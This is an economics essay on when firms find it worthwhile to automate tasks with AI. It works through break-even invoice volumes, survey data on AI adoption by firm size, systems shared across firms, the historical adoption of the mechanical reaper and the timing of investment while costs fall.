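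For a firm that already has the purpose-built system, the only fixed cost that matters is upkeep, which is $12,000 a year for the system and $2,000 for the general model. The firm should keep the system over the old general model if it processes more than about 7,400 invoices a year, but the new model raises that threshold to 50,000. A firm with 30,000 invoices a year would have been right to build the system when only the old model was available, but should now replace it with the new one.

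## Whether general models remove the fixed cost for low-volume work

In the invoice example, the general-purpose model broke even at about 1,600 invoices a year and the purpose-built system at 12,200. The general model needed 1,600 only because its setup and upkeep cost $2,000 a year. If that cost fell to zero, a firm could automate a task that comes up once a year. The argument that general models have already made this possible has four premises:

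1. A general-purpose model does the task well enough without fine-tuning.
2. The firm can cheaply tell it whatever it needs to know about the business.
3. Connecting it to the firm's software is cheap.
4. The firm can trust its output without a costly program of tests.

If all four premises are true, the yearly fixed cost A is close to zero and volume stops mattering. But A is the sum of several costs, so one false premise is enough to make volume matter again. The general model saves $1.27 per invoice, so if testing alone cost $10,000 a year, the firm would need about 7,900 invoices a year to cover it.

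### Doing the task without fine-tuning

The broadest evidence for the first premise comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study that tested 41 large language models on 12,078 examples of 6,648 O*NET tasks. The tasks all involved text, and GPT-4 had estimated that a model could save at least 10 percent of the time on each. Workers with experience in the job rated each answer from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see it. A 7 means the answer is usable without edits but only just good enough, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better.

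| Quality without any edits | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least just good enough | 60.0% |
| At least as good as an average worker | 49.7% |
| Better than an average worker | 27.0% |

The share of usable answers ranged from 49.8 percent in legal work to 69.0 percent in the written part of installation, maintenance and repair. It was 63.9 percent in office and administrative support, which includes invoice work.

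These averages include models from 2023 and 2024. For tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60 percent in mid-2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, the success rate would reach about 79 percent by the end of 2026.

Even 70 percent is plenty if a worker reads the answer. A 90-minute task costs $60 at $40 an hour. Suppose the worker spends 10 minutes writing the request and reading the answer, the model costs $0.50, and the worker does the whole task by hand if the answer is unusable. The expected cost is then

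$6.67 + $0.50 + 0.3 × $60 = $25.17

Whether the model does the task "well enough" depends on whether someone checks the results. If someone does, the model would be worth trying even if only 12 percent of its answers were usable. But few firms would leave a process running unattended if it failed three times in ten.

In the study, success rates also fall only slowly as tasks get longer, which matters because some rare tasks, such as writing an annual report, take many hours. Around the average success rate, a task that takes ten times as long has a success rate only 6.6 percentage points lower. If models failed at a constant rate per hour of work, as Ord found for software agents, a model that succeeded on 60 percent of tasks of one length would succeed on fewer than 1 percent of tasks ten times as long.

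The difference probably comes from the kind of task. A program with one serious bug fails its test, but a manager may accept a memo with a weak paragraph. The raters also saw only the finished text, so they may have accepted some answers with errors that a manager would discover later. The models were also limited to 700 words, which is short for a task that takes a person 15 hours, though Mertens and colleagues think this limit made little difference, since 84 percent of the answers were under 600 words. Still, the first premise is true of a large and growing share of written work, as long as somebody reads the output.

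### Telling the model about the firm

Svanberg and colleagues argued in 2024 that firms would still have to fine-tune vision models, because outside developers haven't seen the firms' private data. For example, a general model may be able to detect cracks, but it probably wasn't trained on photographs of a particular factory's pump housings, and it can't distinguish the scratches that the factory's customers accept from those they reject.

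Current general-purpose models can read images and long documents along with each request, so the factory may no longer have to retrain the model, even though the developer still hasn't seen the housings. The factory can supply the engineering drawing, the quality rules and a dozen photographs of good and bad housings.

Including the manual in every request turns a fixed cost into a running cost. A 40-page manual is roughly 27,000 tokens, so at $2 per million tokens, processing it once costs about 5 cents. A firm that does this 500 times a year pays $27, so for low-volume work it is clearly a better choice than fine-tuning. At ten million uses a year, the firm would pay $540,000 (less if the provider caches the text), and fine-tuning might be worth considering again.

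Two results from earlier sections support the second premise for documents. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o read head scan reports about as well as the small model that Mansuri and colleagues trained for that task, and the models in Ahuja's tests copied fields from fund documents without error. The evidence is weaker for the pump housings. Mertens and colleagues tested only written work, and a model that reads manuals well may still miss a hairline crack. The factory also needs a camera and proper lighting. If this equipment costs $3,000 and lasts three years (invented figures), the factory pays $1,000 a year for it however good the model is.

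Some of a firm's knowledge isn't written down. A clerk may remember that one supplier tends to charge for freight twice. If someone needed 20 hours to collect and write up such rules, the cost would be $800, or about $267 a year over three years. At $1.27 per invoice, that would add only about 210 invoices a year to the break-even volume.

Mertens and colleagues put everything the model needed into the prompt. They note that in practice this information may be difficult or expensive to gather, and that regulation may restrict its use. So the second premise is plausible for a firm with good written records that it is free to share with the model, but doubtful for one whose records are scattered over several systems.

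### Connecting it to the firm's software

To process invoices without a clerk, a model has to fetch them from the mailbox, look up the purchase orders and enter the results in the accounting system. Somebody has to give it access to each system, decide what it may change and plan for outages.

For language models, the last-mile cost is therefore less for labeled data and more for people's time. That helps, because data was a large part of the cost of vision systems, but the cost of people's time may be harder to reduce. Brookings pointed out that data or staff will become the bottleneck if their cost falls more slowly than the cost of computing. In Svanberg and colleagues' bare-bones case, where data and computing were free, about half of the exposed pay still wasn't worth automating.

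Most of the evidence on integration costs is indirect. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries. Most of the firms used off-the-shelf AI products but integrated them unevenly into their operations. Lack of time, maintenance costs and missing skills made it harder to use digital tools well. According to Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI but 76 percent remain*, the survey reached firms through online platforms, so they were more digitally mature than most. Integration is probably harder for a typical small firm.

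Coding agents, which write and test software, should make the connections cheaper. García-Carrasco and colleagues' agents wrote working programs for 6 to 13 cents each in model fees, and Backman built a website that wouldn't have been worth the effort before. But writing code is only part of the cost of a system. The table shows the effect of different savings on the purpose-built invoice system, which costs $60,000 to build and $12,000 a year to maintain.

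| Effect of coding agents | Yearly fixed cost | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|
| None | $32,000 | 12,200 |
| Half of the build costs a tenth as much | $23,000 | 8,700 |
| The whole build costs a tenth as much | $14,000 | 5,300 |
| Build and upkeep both cost a tenth as much | $3,200 | 1,200 |

In the second row, coding accounts for half the build cost, and meetings, permissions and training account for the rest. Agents do the coding for a tenth of the price, but the break-even volume falls by less than a third. It falls to around a thousand only if upkeep also gets cheaper. Even if an agent built the bare-bones vision system for free, the system's five-year cost would fall by only 23 percent.

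Agents can presumably do many of the repairs too, but someone has to notice when a repair is needed and confirm that it worked. Cheaply built tools can also be poor, as they usually were in Sonthalia and colleagues' tests. So the third premise is becoming more plausible as coding agents improve, but it isn't yet true of software that has to keep working unattended.

### Trusting it without a long test

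A test needs roughly the same number of cases whether a firm processes a thousand invoices a year or a million. A firm with 40 invoices a month would take about four months to collect the 165 error-free invoices it needs before it can safely stop checking. If a missed error cost $5,000, the firm would need 18,000 error-free invoices, which would take more than 37 years to collect.

Collecting enough test cases is therefore a fixed cost that a better model doesn't remove. A low-volume firm may not be able to collect enough, however much it spends, because the cases don't exist yet. It could test the system on old or invented invoices, but these may not resemble next year's. It should also repeat at least part of the test whenever the supplier replaces the model.

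Security and compliance also add costs that hardly depend on volume. A model that reads incoming mail and can make payments needs protection against messages written to trick it. Someone has to limit what it can pay and keep a record of what it did. In Cruickshank and Kohtz's estimate for an army vision system, renewal and certification made up more than half of a basic year's upkeep. An accounts department wouldn't need military certification, so the estimate is a poor guide to the usual amount, but it shows that approval can cost more than maintaining the model itself.

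Most firms avoid the problem by leaving people in charge. A Eurobarometer survey, described in The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), found that 42 percent of small and mid-sized European firms use AI or related software to manage work. Most of them called their use limited and experimental, and only 2 percent fully automate decisions. One would expect this if the fourth premise were false. But the survey was partly about decisions on tasks, schedules and staffing, which firms may want to leave to people however reliable the software is.

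### An assistant needs no project

All of these costs change when an employee uses a chatbot directly. The employee supplies the details about the firm, copies the text in and out, and checks the answer, so the firm doesn't need a connection or test program.

The table compares three ways of using a general model for invoices, again with invented numbers. In the first, a clerk with a $30-a-month assistant spends 3.5 minutes per invoice on uploading, checking and copying. The second is the general model from the previous section, which is connected to the firm's software and needs a two-minute check per invoice. In both, 2 invoices in 100 still go wrong, and each error costs $50. The third uses a better model that reaches the same error rate without a check, but testing, security and monitoring raise its fixed cost.

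| Arrangement | Yearly fixed cost | Saving per invoice | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk uses an assistant | $360 | $0.67 | 540 |
| Connected model, clerk checks | $2,000 | $1.27 | 1,600 |
| Connected model, nobody checks | $10,000 | $2.60 | 3,800 |

Even the figure of 540 is too high for most clerks, because the subscription also covers their other work. It pays for itself once it saves a clerk 9 hours a year across all tasks. If the clerk already has it for letters and spreadsheets, using it for invoices pays from the first invoice. The argument is therefore basically right for assistants, because the fixed cost is per worker rather than per task, and how often any one task comes up no longer matters.

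But a firm with 40 invoices a month saves only about $320 a year and still pays for 28 hours of the clerk's time, compared with 48 hours by hand. The connected model with a check becomes the cheapest option only above about 2,700 invoices a year, and the unattended model becomes the cheapest above about 6,000. General models let low-volume firms use AI, but how much labor they can save still depends on their volume.

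An assistant also copes better with change. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, describes using GPT-6 Astra to redraw a chart of AI use by firm size from a government spreadsheet, a job nobody would have commissioned software for. The survey behind the spreadsheet had changed its question in November 2025, so older answers were no longer comparable. In October 2026 it changed the wording again, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Willison was there to notice these changes, but a program that redrew the chart automatically every two weeks would need some way to detect them, or it might draw a misleading line across them.

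*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes answers from about 117,000 American businesses to the same Census Bureau survey. Around the turn of 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function such as marketing, and workers used it for their own tasks in 23 percent. The paper notes that either can happen without the other. Processes that run without human involvement are probably rarer than 18 percent, because a marketing department that uses AI may just be using chatbots.

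Similarly, firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in changing their operations, were more likely to report that AI had reduced employment. Use by individual workers had no significant link to these reductions once the analysis accounted for those two factors. These are correlations, and only 2 percent of firms reported a reduction. Still, they are consistent with the idea that assistants save workers small amounts of time, while larger projects let firms cut whole jobs.

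Workers may also use assistants that their employers don't count. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared surveys from late 2025 and reported that about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, while about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work. Part of the difference arises because large firms adopt more and employ many of the workers.

### AI use by firm size

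If fixed costs had vanished, small firms should use AI about as readily as large ones. They don't. Willison's chart gives these averages for American firms over the six surveys up to early October 2026:

| Number of employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The largest firms are almost twice as likely to use AI as those with 5 to 9 employees. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that between December 2025 and May 2026, use rose only among firms with at least 20 employees. By October, use was also rising among smaller firms, and 24.6 percent of all businesses used AI, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). Only about one in ten businesses answered the survey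 in the period Bonney and colleagues studied, so small differences between groups may not be meaningful.

The gap is wider in the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. In 2025, 52.0 percent of large firms and 17.4 percent of small ones used AI, according to the OECD (2026). ICSB's *SME AI adoption gap widens*, from an association for small-business research, gives almost identical figures and compares them with 2023:

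| Firm size | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 7% | 17.5% |
| Medium | 13.6% | 29.5% |
| Large | 30.4% | 52.1% |

The gap in AI use between large and small firms grew from 23 to 35 percentage points, but the ratio of their adoption rates fell from 4.3 to 3.0. Small firms in 2025 still used AI less than large firms had in 2023, so they were more than two years behind.

Newer figures from Germany look similar. In 2026, 37 percent of firms with at least 10 employees used AI, up from 26 percent a year earlier, according to the national statistics office (Destatis, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). The share was 73 percent for large firms and 33 percent for small ones (Retail-News, *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen in Deutschland nutzt inzwischen KI*, 2026).

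Much of this use requires no investment. Engels and Scheufen (2026), in *KI in Unternehmen*, found that about six in ten German firms in industry and related services now use AI, but often only free tools. Similarly, European Central Bank research reported in PYMNTS's *Only 7% of EU Companies Considered 'Intensive' AI Users* (2026) found that 70 percent of the euro area firms surveyed used AI, but only 7 percent used it intensively. So these surveys find a wide gap between large and small firms even though they count the uses with the lowest fixed cost. The gap may well be wider for unattended processes.

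Payments are a stricter measure of AI use than survey answers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports an index from Ramp, a company that provides business cards and payment software. More than half of the businesses in the index paid for an AI product in September 2026, but small businesses again lagged. However, JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, also using payment records, concludes that falling costs have lowered the barriers to AI and helped it spread unusually fast. These findings can both be true if prices have fallen for everyone but other costs still weigh more on small firms.

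### Why large firms use less per employee

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) links customer records for ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of the chatbot that organizations buy and manage centrally, to the financial accounts of American public companies. The researchers all either work for OpenAI, which sells the product, or were paid by it as contractors to do the research. The median adopter had 2,934 employees and the median non-adopter 424. Within an industry, companies in the top quarter by revenue were 7.2 percentage points more likely to adopt than the others.

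Among companies that had adopted it, however, larger ones had fewer active users, messages and tokens per employee. A fixed cost would produce this pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that adopting the product costs a company $50,000 a year in security reviews, administration and training, on top of the price of licenses. A company with 500 employees needs an average gain of $100 per employee to cover this, while one with 5,000 needs only $10. The smaller company will adopt only if its staff would use the product a lot, so the small companies that adopt will be unusually heavy users.

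Another possible explanation is simpler: a large company may buy licenses for only one department, which lowers the average for the whole workforce. Chatterji and colleagues suggest a mechanical or organizational effect of scale, but they can't distinguish between these possibilities with their data. They also caution that public companies are large by ordinary standards, so the pattern may be different among small private firms. Some of the companies counted as non-adopters surely use a competitor's product.

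### Other reasons for the gap

Some of the size gap may come from how surveys count. A firm with more workers is more likely to have at least one who uses AI, even if firm size doesn't affect any individual's chance of using it. If every worker had an independent 5 percent chance of using it, 14 percent of firms with 3 workers would have a user, compared with 54 percent of firms with 15 workers and practically all firms with 250. The gap in the American data is much smaller than that, presumably because large firms don't answer yes when only one worker uses AI. Still, a size gap in "any use" doesn't by itself prove that fixed costs remain.

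The smallest firms don't fit the fixed-cost explanation well either. Firms with 1 to 4 employees report slightly more AI use than those with 5 to 19. This may be partly because an owner who works almost alone can subscribe to an assistant without asking anybody. Age may also matter, if tiny firms tend to be new. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found more use among younger firms and more productive ones.

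Industry affects AI adoption more than firm size does, according to the FRED Blog. In the Census Bureau's figures for May 2026, 39.7 percent of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with around 14 percent in retail. If small firms are more common in industries with little office work, they will appear slow to adopt AI even if size has no effect. But industry can't explain the whole gap, because Chatterji and colleagues found that adoption also differed by size among public companies in the same industry.

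Large firms may also be better prepared to use AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that companies that had spent more per employee on administration, sales and research in earlier years were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise. They interpret this spending as a sign of organizational capabilities that help a firm find uses for AI and fit it into its work. This explanation partly overlaps with the fixed-cost one, since such a firm may have paid some of the fixed cost before AI arrived.

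Latvia's statistics office allows a comparison with older technology. Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) gives these shares for 2026:

| Technology | Large firms | Small firms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 97.8% | 65.9% | 1.5 |
| Paid cloud services | 87.3% | 46.0% | 1.9 |
| Software for planning a firm's resources | 96.1% | 33.0% | 2.9 |
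| Software for managing customers | 61.6% | 15.8% | 3.9 |
| AI | 62.9% | 15.3% | 4.1 |
| Software for analyzing business data | 78.2% | 10.6% | 7.4 |

In Latvia, AI use varies with firm size much as the use of customer-management software does, and quite unlike the use of websites. Somebody has to set up customer-management software and fill it with data, so the similarity suggests that AI still has a fixed cost. But small firms may also have less need for such software. The owner of a workshop with twelve customers can remember them all, and may not have many documents for a model to read.

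Small firms can also find it harder to borrow for AI. According to a European Central Bank paper covered in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), much AI spending goes on software, cloud services and organizational capabilities, which make poor collateral. A firm may then have to fund AI itself or accept more expensive credit, which raises the discount rate in the calculation.

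Finally, the gap varies widely between countries. *The SME AI adoption blueprint*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), reproduces figures that put the adoption gap between larger and smaller firms at 1.67 in the United States, 2.85 in Germany and 4.72 in Italy. Firms in all three countries can use largely the same models at similar prices. Differences in survey methods may explain some of the variation, but the rest must come from things like skills, industries and existing software. Cheaper models alone are therefore unlikely to close the gap in Italy.

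## Sharing one system among many firms

A firm whose volume doesn't justify building a system may still be able to rent one. In pooled deployment, often sold as AI-as-a-service, a vendor builds the system once, connects it to many customers and charges each of them. This can be profitable even if no customer could afford to build the system alone.

### Adding up the customers' volumes

At the costs Svanberg and colleagues used, the system for checking baking ingredients must serve about 150 bakers to recover its engineering cost. Thirty bakeries with five bakers each could reach that number by sharing one system.

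Let A be the yearly fixed cost of the shared system, and a the further yearly cost of each customer, such as connecting the system to that customer's software and answering its questions. If n customers each have a volume of V and every use saves s, the system pays when

n × V × s > A + n × a

and the break-even volume per customer is

(A/n + a) / s

The table applies this to the purpose-built invoice system, with A at $32,000 and s at $2.63. The $3,000 is invented.

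| Number of customers | Break-even per customer if a is zero | Break-even per customer if a is $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,200 | 13,300 |
| 10 | 1,220 | 2,360 |
| 100 | 122 | 1,260 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1,150 |

With a thousand customers, each one's share of A is $32 per year, but a customer still needs 1,150 invoices to break even because sharing doesn't reduce a. General-purpose models are an extreme case of sharing, since their developers spread the cost of training over all their customers. Most of the fixed costs that remain for a small firm, such as connections and tests, therefore belong to a.

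The customer doesn't need to know any of this, because it only compares the price with what it would save. If the vendor charges purely by use and the customer spends nothing on setup, volume doesn't affect the customer's decision. This is the case in the older task models, where firms rent equipment at a market price.

### Pooled estimates for computer vision

Svanberg and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2026) both recalculated their results for systems shared among firms. Svanberg and colleagues counted a task as worth automating if the total pay for it across an industry or the whole country exceeded the cost of building and running one system. Li and colleagues treated each industry, and then the whole economy, as a single user that picks the cheapest degree of automation. Their narrowest grouping uses four-digit North American industry codes, which put bakeries and tortilla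 makers together. The table shows how much of the pay for vision tasks goes to work worth automating.

| Who shares one system | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (each firm builds its own) | 23% | 10.8% |
| A narrow industry group (four digits) | – | 96.7% |
| A broader industry group (three digits) | – | 98.3% |
| A sector (two digits) | – | 99.1% |
| The whole US economy | 88% | 99.6% |

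In the 2026 study, moving from single firms to narrow industry groups adds 86 percentage points, and expanding to the whole economy adds only 3 more. The 2024 study also found most of the necessary scale within industry groups. A vendor could therefore specialize in one industry, where tasks are more alike, without losing much scale.

The 2026 estimates are lower than the 2024 ones for a single firm but higher when sharing is widest. The newer study's higher costs for building and retraining matter a lot to one firm but very little to an industry with a very large wage bill. The 2024 study also leaves out partial automation, which is probably part of the reason it finds 12 percent of the pay not worth automating even with one system for the whole country.

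These high percentages apply to a modest sum. Li and colleagues estimate that even if firms shared systems across the whole economy, the pay worth automating would be less than 4 percent of all US pay.

### Whether partial automation lasts

Full automation accounts for 95.8 points of the 99.6 percent, and partial automation for only 3.8. This is in some tension with the paper's claim that partial automation is often the long-run outcome. The claim fits firms that build alone, where most automation is partial, and complex tasks such as identifying species, which people would still partly do even if their whole industry shared a system. Li and colleagues also describe economy-wide sharing as an upper bound, so they may be assuming that sharing stays incomplete in the long run.

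But they also call sharing within industries realistic in the near term, and in their model, people keep little of the visual work at that scale. Only 10.6 percent of narrow industry groups adopt partial automation, and where they do, the system does 93.4 percent of the task on average. Partial automation probably lasts where tasks are complex or firms can't share a system, and gives way to full automation elsewhere.

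"Full" refers only to the visual part of a task, however, so people may keep some of the work even in the economy-wide case.

### Why a vendor won't reach every firm

Both studies assume that a system built for a task will work wherever the task occurs, but one of Svanberg and colleagues' own case studies suggests otherwise. A maker of industrial parts wanted software to identify the right replacement from a customer's photograph of a broken part. Another manufacturer may have the same task but a different catalog, so a vendor would need new photographs and labels for each manufacturer. This would move much of the cost from A to a in the formula above, and sharing would save much less.

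The manufacturers would also have to supply the photographs, and they may not want to. A firm that gives its data to a vendor helps improve a product its competitors can buy. Some companies have agreed to share data anyway, as in a self-driving collaboration with the chipmaker Nvidia. Government rules could make such agreements easier or harder.

Finding customers also costs money. Svanberg and colleagues expect shared systems to win only part of their market, because organizations resist change and workers may resist having their tasks automated. They cite a sales blog's claim that as few as 20 percent of attempts to sell IT to large organizations succeed. Suppose each attempt costs $5,000 and a customer stays for five years (invented numbers). At one success in five, a new customer costs $25,000, or $5,000 a year, so it isn't worth pursuing firms with fewer than about 1,900 invoices a year,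 which are the ones that most need a shared system. Selling online without salespeople would avoid much of this expense, but only if customers can also set up the system themselves.

Partial adoption also makes it harder to pay for the system itself. If a vendor's customers do only a fifth of an industry's work, the industry's total pay for the task must be about five times what the pooled calculation requires.

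A firm could reach the necessary scale by taking business from its competitors instead of selling them software. Svanberg and colleagues doubt this will happen often, because vision tasks are too small a part of most firms' costs for cheaper vision work to win many customers.

### How a markup moves the break-even point

The pooled estimates count what a system costs to build and run, but customers pay the vendor's price. A vendor can charge well above cost if its customers have no close substitute.

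In the invoice example, the customer saves $2.83 per invoice after checking and errors but before paying for the system. Suppose the customer also spends $1,000 a year on its own side of the arrangement, mostly staff time, and the vendor's full cost is $0.50 per invoice (both invented). At a price of p per invoice, the customer's break-even volume is

$1,000 / ($2.83 − p)

| Price per invoice | Markup over cost | Customer's break-even volume |
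|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | none | 430 |
| $1.00 | 100% | 550 |
| $2.00 | 300% | 1,200 |
| $2.50 | 400% | 3,000 |
| $2.83 or more | over 460% | none |

Raising the price from $0.50 to $1.00 excludes few customers because most of the saving remains, but raising it from $2.00 to $2.50 more than doubles the break-even volume.

A flat yearly fee is harder on small customers. If the vendor charged $3,000 a year, the customer would need about 1,400 invoices to break even, or about 2,500 if the fee were $6,000.

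How much a vendor can charge depends on the customer's best alternative. A firm with 50,000 invoices a year could build its own system and save $99,500, so it won't pay a vendor more than about $0.82 per invoice. A firm with 5,000 invoices would lose money on its own system. Its best alternative is the connected general-purpose model with a clerk's check, which saves it $4,350 a year, so it would pay a vendor up to about $1.76 per invoice. A vendor that can price each customer separately could charge the small firm about twice as much per invoice as the large one.

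Without the general-purpose model, the small firm's only alternative would be the clerk, and the vendor could charge up to $2.63. General-purpose models can thus help low-volume firms that never use them, by limiting what a specialized vendor can charge.

### The reaper and the threshold farm

Nineteenth-century farmers faced a similar decision about the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Obed Hussey and Cyrus McCormick patented reapers in 1833 and 1834, but farmers didn't buy them in large numbers until the mid-1850s, as Rhodes (2016) recounts in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*.

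In 1966, the economist Paul David blamed the delay mainly on the small size of farms. A reaper cost the same however little grain it cut, so it paid only on farms above a threshold acreage. This threshold is the break-even volume A/s, measured in acres instead of invoices. *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, an unsigned paper that reviews the debate, gives David's threshold as 46 acres of wheat at the beginning of the 1850s. From 1849 to 1853 the threshold was 21 acres above the average farm's wheat acreage, and over the next four years the gap shrank to 5 acres. Rhodes explains that farms were growing as grain production moved to the Midwest, while railroad building lowered the threshold by raising the price of labor relative to machines.

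Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, objected that farmers often shared reapers, so the relevant acreage was all the grain that one machine cut, whoever owned the field. In a random sample from McCormick's sales ledgers, 24 percent of the reapers sold in 1854 and 23 percent of those sold in 1859 had joint buyers, not counting cases where the second person only guaranteed the loan. Other farmers bought a reaper alone and cut their neighbors' grain for a fee.

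Sharing a reaper looks sensible on these figures. If the 46-acre threshold was 21 acres above the average, an average farm had about 25 acres of wheat, so two such farms together would have passed it. One reaper could cut about 110 acres a year (Pomfret 1974, *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*), enough for four average farms.

Olmstead also thought that David's threshold was too low, partly because early reapers often wore out within about five years. After a critic, Lewis Jones, corrected the original calculation, Olmstead (1979) reported in *The Diffusion of the Reaper* that revising two of David's inputs raised the threshold by about 93 percent. That increase would raise a threshold of 46 acres to about 89, more than three average farms had between them. If the true threshold was higher, early sales are harder to explain unless farmers shared reapers.

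Sharing wasn't necessarily very profitable for the owner. Hiring a reaper cost 50 to 75 cents an acre, according to an 1852 comment, so cutting 110 acres would have brought in $55 to $83. McCormick's machines cost about $120 to $155 in the eastern states during the 1850s. McCormick advertised in 1849 that many buyers had earned back the cost in one year by harvesting for neighbors, but two or three years seems more believable at these rates.

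Threshing machines, which separate the grain from the stalks, had a larger fixed cost, at $500 to $1,000, and needed nine men to run. Few midwestern farmers bought their own, and traveling crews threshed for about five cents a bushel, according to *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*. At that rate, a crew had to thresh 10,000 bushels to cover the price of a $500 machine, not counting wages. The crews' business was much like that of a modern vendor that charges customers per invoice.

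### What later research concluded

The threshold explained adoption better in Canada. Pomfret (1976), in *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario*, used the whole distribution of farm sizes instead of the average and reproduced the slow start and later surge in Ontario's use of reapers. Improvements in the machines explained the most, followed by larger grain acreages and then by wages and prices. Pomfret found no evidence that Ontario's farmers shared reapers. Farms that might have cooperated were seldom next to each other, and early reapers were hard to move, especially over Ontario's uneven ground.

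Olmstead and Rhode (1995), in *Beyond the Threshold*, found stronger evidence for sharing in the United States. They examined extensive new data on early buyers and found a surprising number of small farms among them. They concluded that local markets and cooperative exchanges for reaper services had sped up adoption, and they questioned the usefulness of a threshold for each farm. Every machine still needed enough grain to meet the threshold, but where farmers could trade a reaper's services, that grain could come from farms across a neighborhood.

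The acreage wasn't fixed either. Olmstead pointed out in 1975 that owning a reaper may have led farmers to plant more grain. Olmstead and Rhode, in *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, later found that farm size and tractor adoption each increased the other. Anyone who compares farm sizes with a break-even point can therefore mistake a result of adoption for its cause.

A modern case is Uganda, where Bassi, Muoio and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Scale Collectively*, surveyed small manufacturers and found an active rental market for large machines. In an earlier version, Bassi, Muoio and colleagues (2021) estimated that allowing for these rentals raised the average firm's effective size from 5 to 8.8 employees and the share of firms with an effective size above 10 employees from 5 to 33 percent.

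Software is easier to share than a reaper in some ways. A reaper can be in only one field at a time, and neighbors' grain ripens at about the same time, whereas an invoice system can serve a thousand firms at once from any distance. But the reaper needed little adaptation because wheat fields are much alike, while an AI vendor may have to adapt its system to every customer's catalog or accounting software. That adaptation probably costs more than the history of the reaper would suggest.

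The reaper also shows how quickly market power can change. When the early patents expired, many competitors entered the market. Olmstead's *The Civil War as a Catalyst of Technological Change in Agriculture* cites guesses that McCormick sold 16 to 25 percent of all reapers and mowers in the late 1850s, and puts the company's share at about 5 percent by 1870. Manufacturers barely raised their prices between 1861 and 1864, even though the price of lumber more than doubled and the prices of iron and coal almost tripled. No single maker seems to have had much control over prices in those years. In 1902, after a five-year price war, McCormick's company merged with its four largest competitors to form International Harvester. So low prices while many vendors compete are weak evidence of what their customers will pay later.

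## Deciding when to invest while costs are falling

A firm that could profitably build a system this year can usually build it next year instead. If the build cost is falling, the firm may save more by waiting than it loses by doing the work by hand for another year.

### The waiting rule

Suppose the build cost F falls by a share g each year, the discount rate is d, and the system never wears out. Building now costs F. Building in a year costs (1 − g) × F, which is worth (1 − g) × F / (1 + d) today. Waiting a year therefore saves

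F − (1 − g) × F / (1 + d) = F × (d + g) / (1 + d)

In exchange, the firm gives up one year's net saving, which is V × s minus the upkeep M. The savings in all later years are the same either way, so they drop out. The firm should build now if

V × s − M > F × (d + g) / (1 + d)

When costs fall steadily, deciding whether to build now requires looking only one year ahead. The right-hand side shrinks every year while the left-hand side does not, so if building now is better than waiting one year, it is also better than waiting longer.

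The table applies the rule, with a discount rate of 5 percent, to the invoice system, which costs $60,000 to build and $12,000 a year to maintain. The last column assumes that the firm has to buy a new system every three years, at the price at that time.

| Yearly fall in build cost | Invoices needed if the system never wears out | Invoices needed if it lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,600 | 12,500 |
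| 10% | 7,800 | 13,300 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 14,300 |
| 50% | 16,500 | 17,900 |

Falling costs matter less for the short-lived system, because a firm that buys early soon gets another chance to buy at a lower price.

Suppose a firm processes 10,000 invoices a year and can automate the work with a system that never wears out and whose build cost halves every year. The system would save about $14,300 a year after upkeep.

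| When the firm builds | Total gain in today's money |
|---|---|
| Now | $241,000 |
| After 1 year | $258,100 |
| After 2 years | $259,400 |
| After 3 years | $253,500 |

Building now is clearly profitable, but waiting two years is worth $18,400 more.

Only upfront costs belong in g. AI prices have fallen very fast, but a firm that already has a system benefits from cheaper inference too, as long as it can switch models. Cheaper inference is a reason to wait only if the firm would have to rebuild the system to use it.

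### Uncertainty and sunk costs

Uncertainty can make waiting worthwhile even if costs aren't expected to fall. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10 percent, building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386.

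The $86 difference is the value of being able to decide later. Being able to wait is valuable because the investment is irreversible, and the owner can't get the $800 back if the price falls. Custom software is much like this, since hardly anyone else would buy a program written for one firm's accounts department. But waiting also costs the owner a year's revenue, so building at once would be better if the factory cost less than $642.

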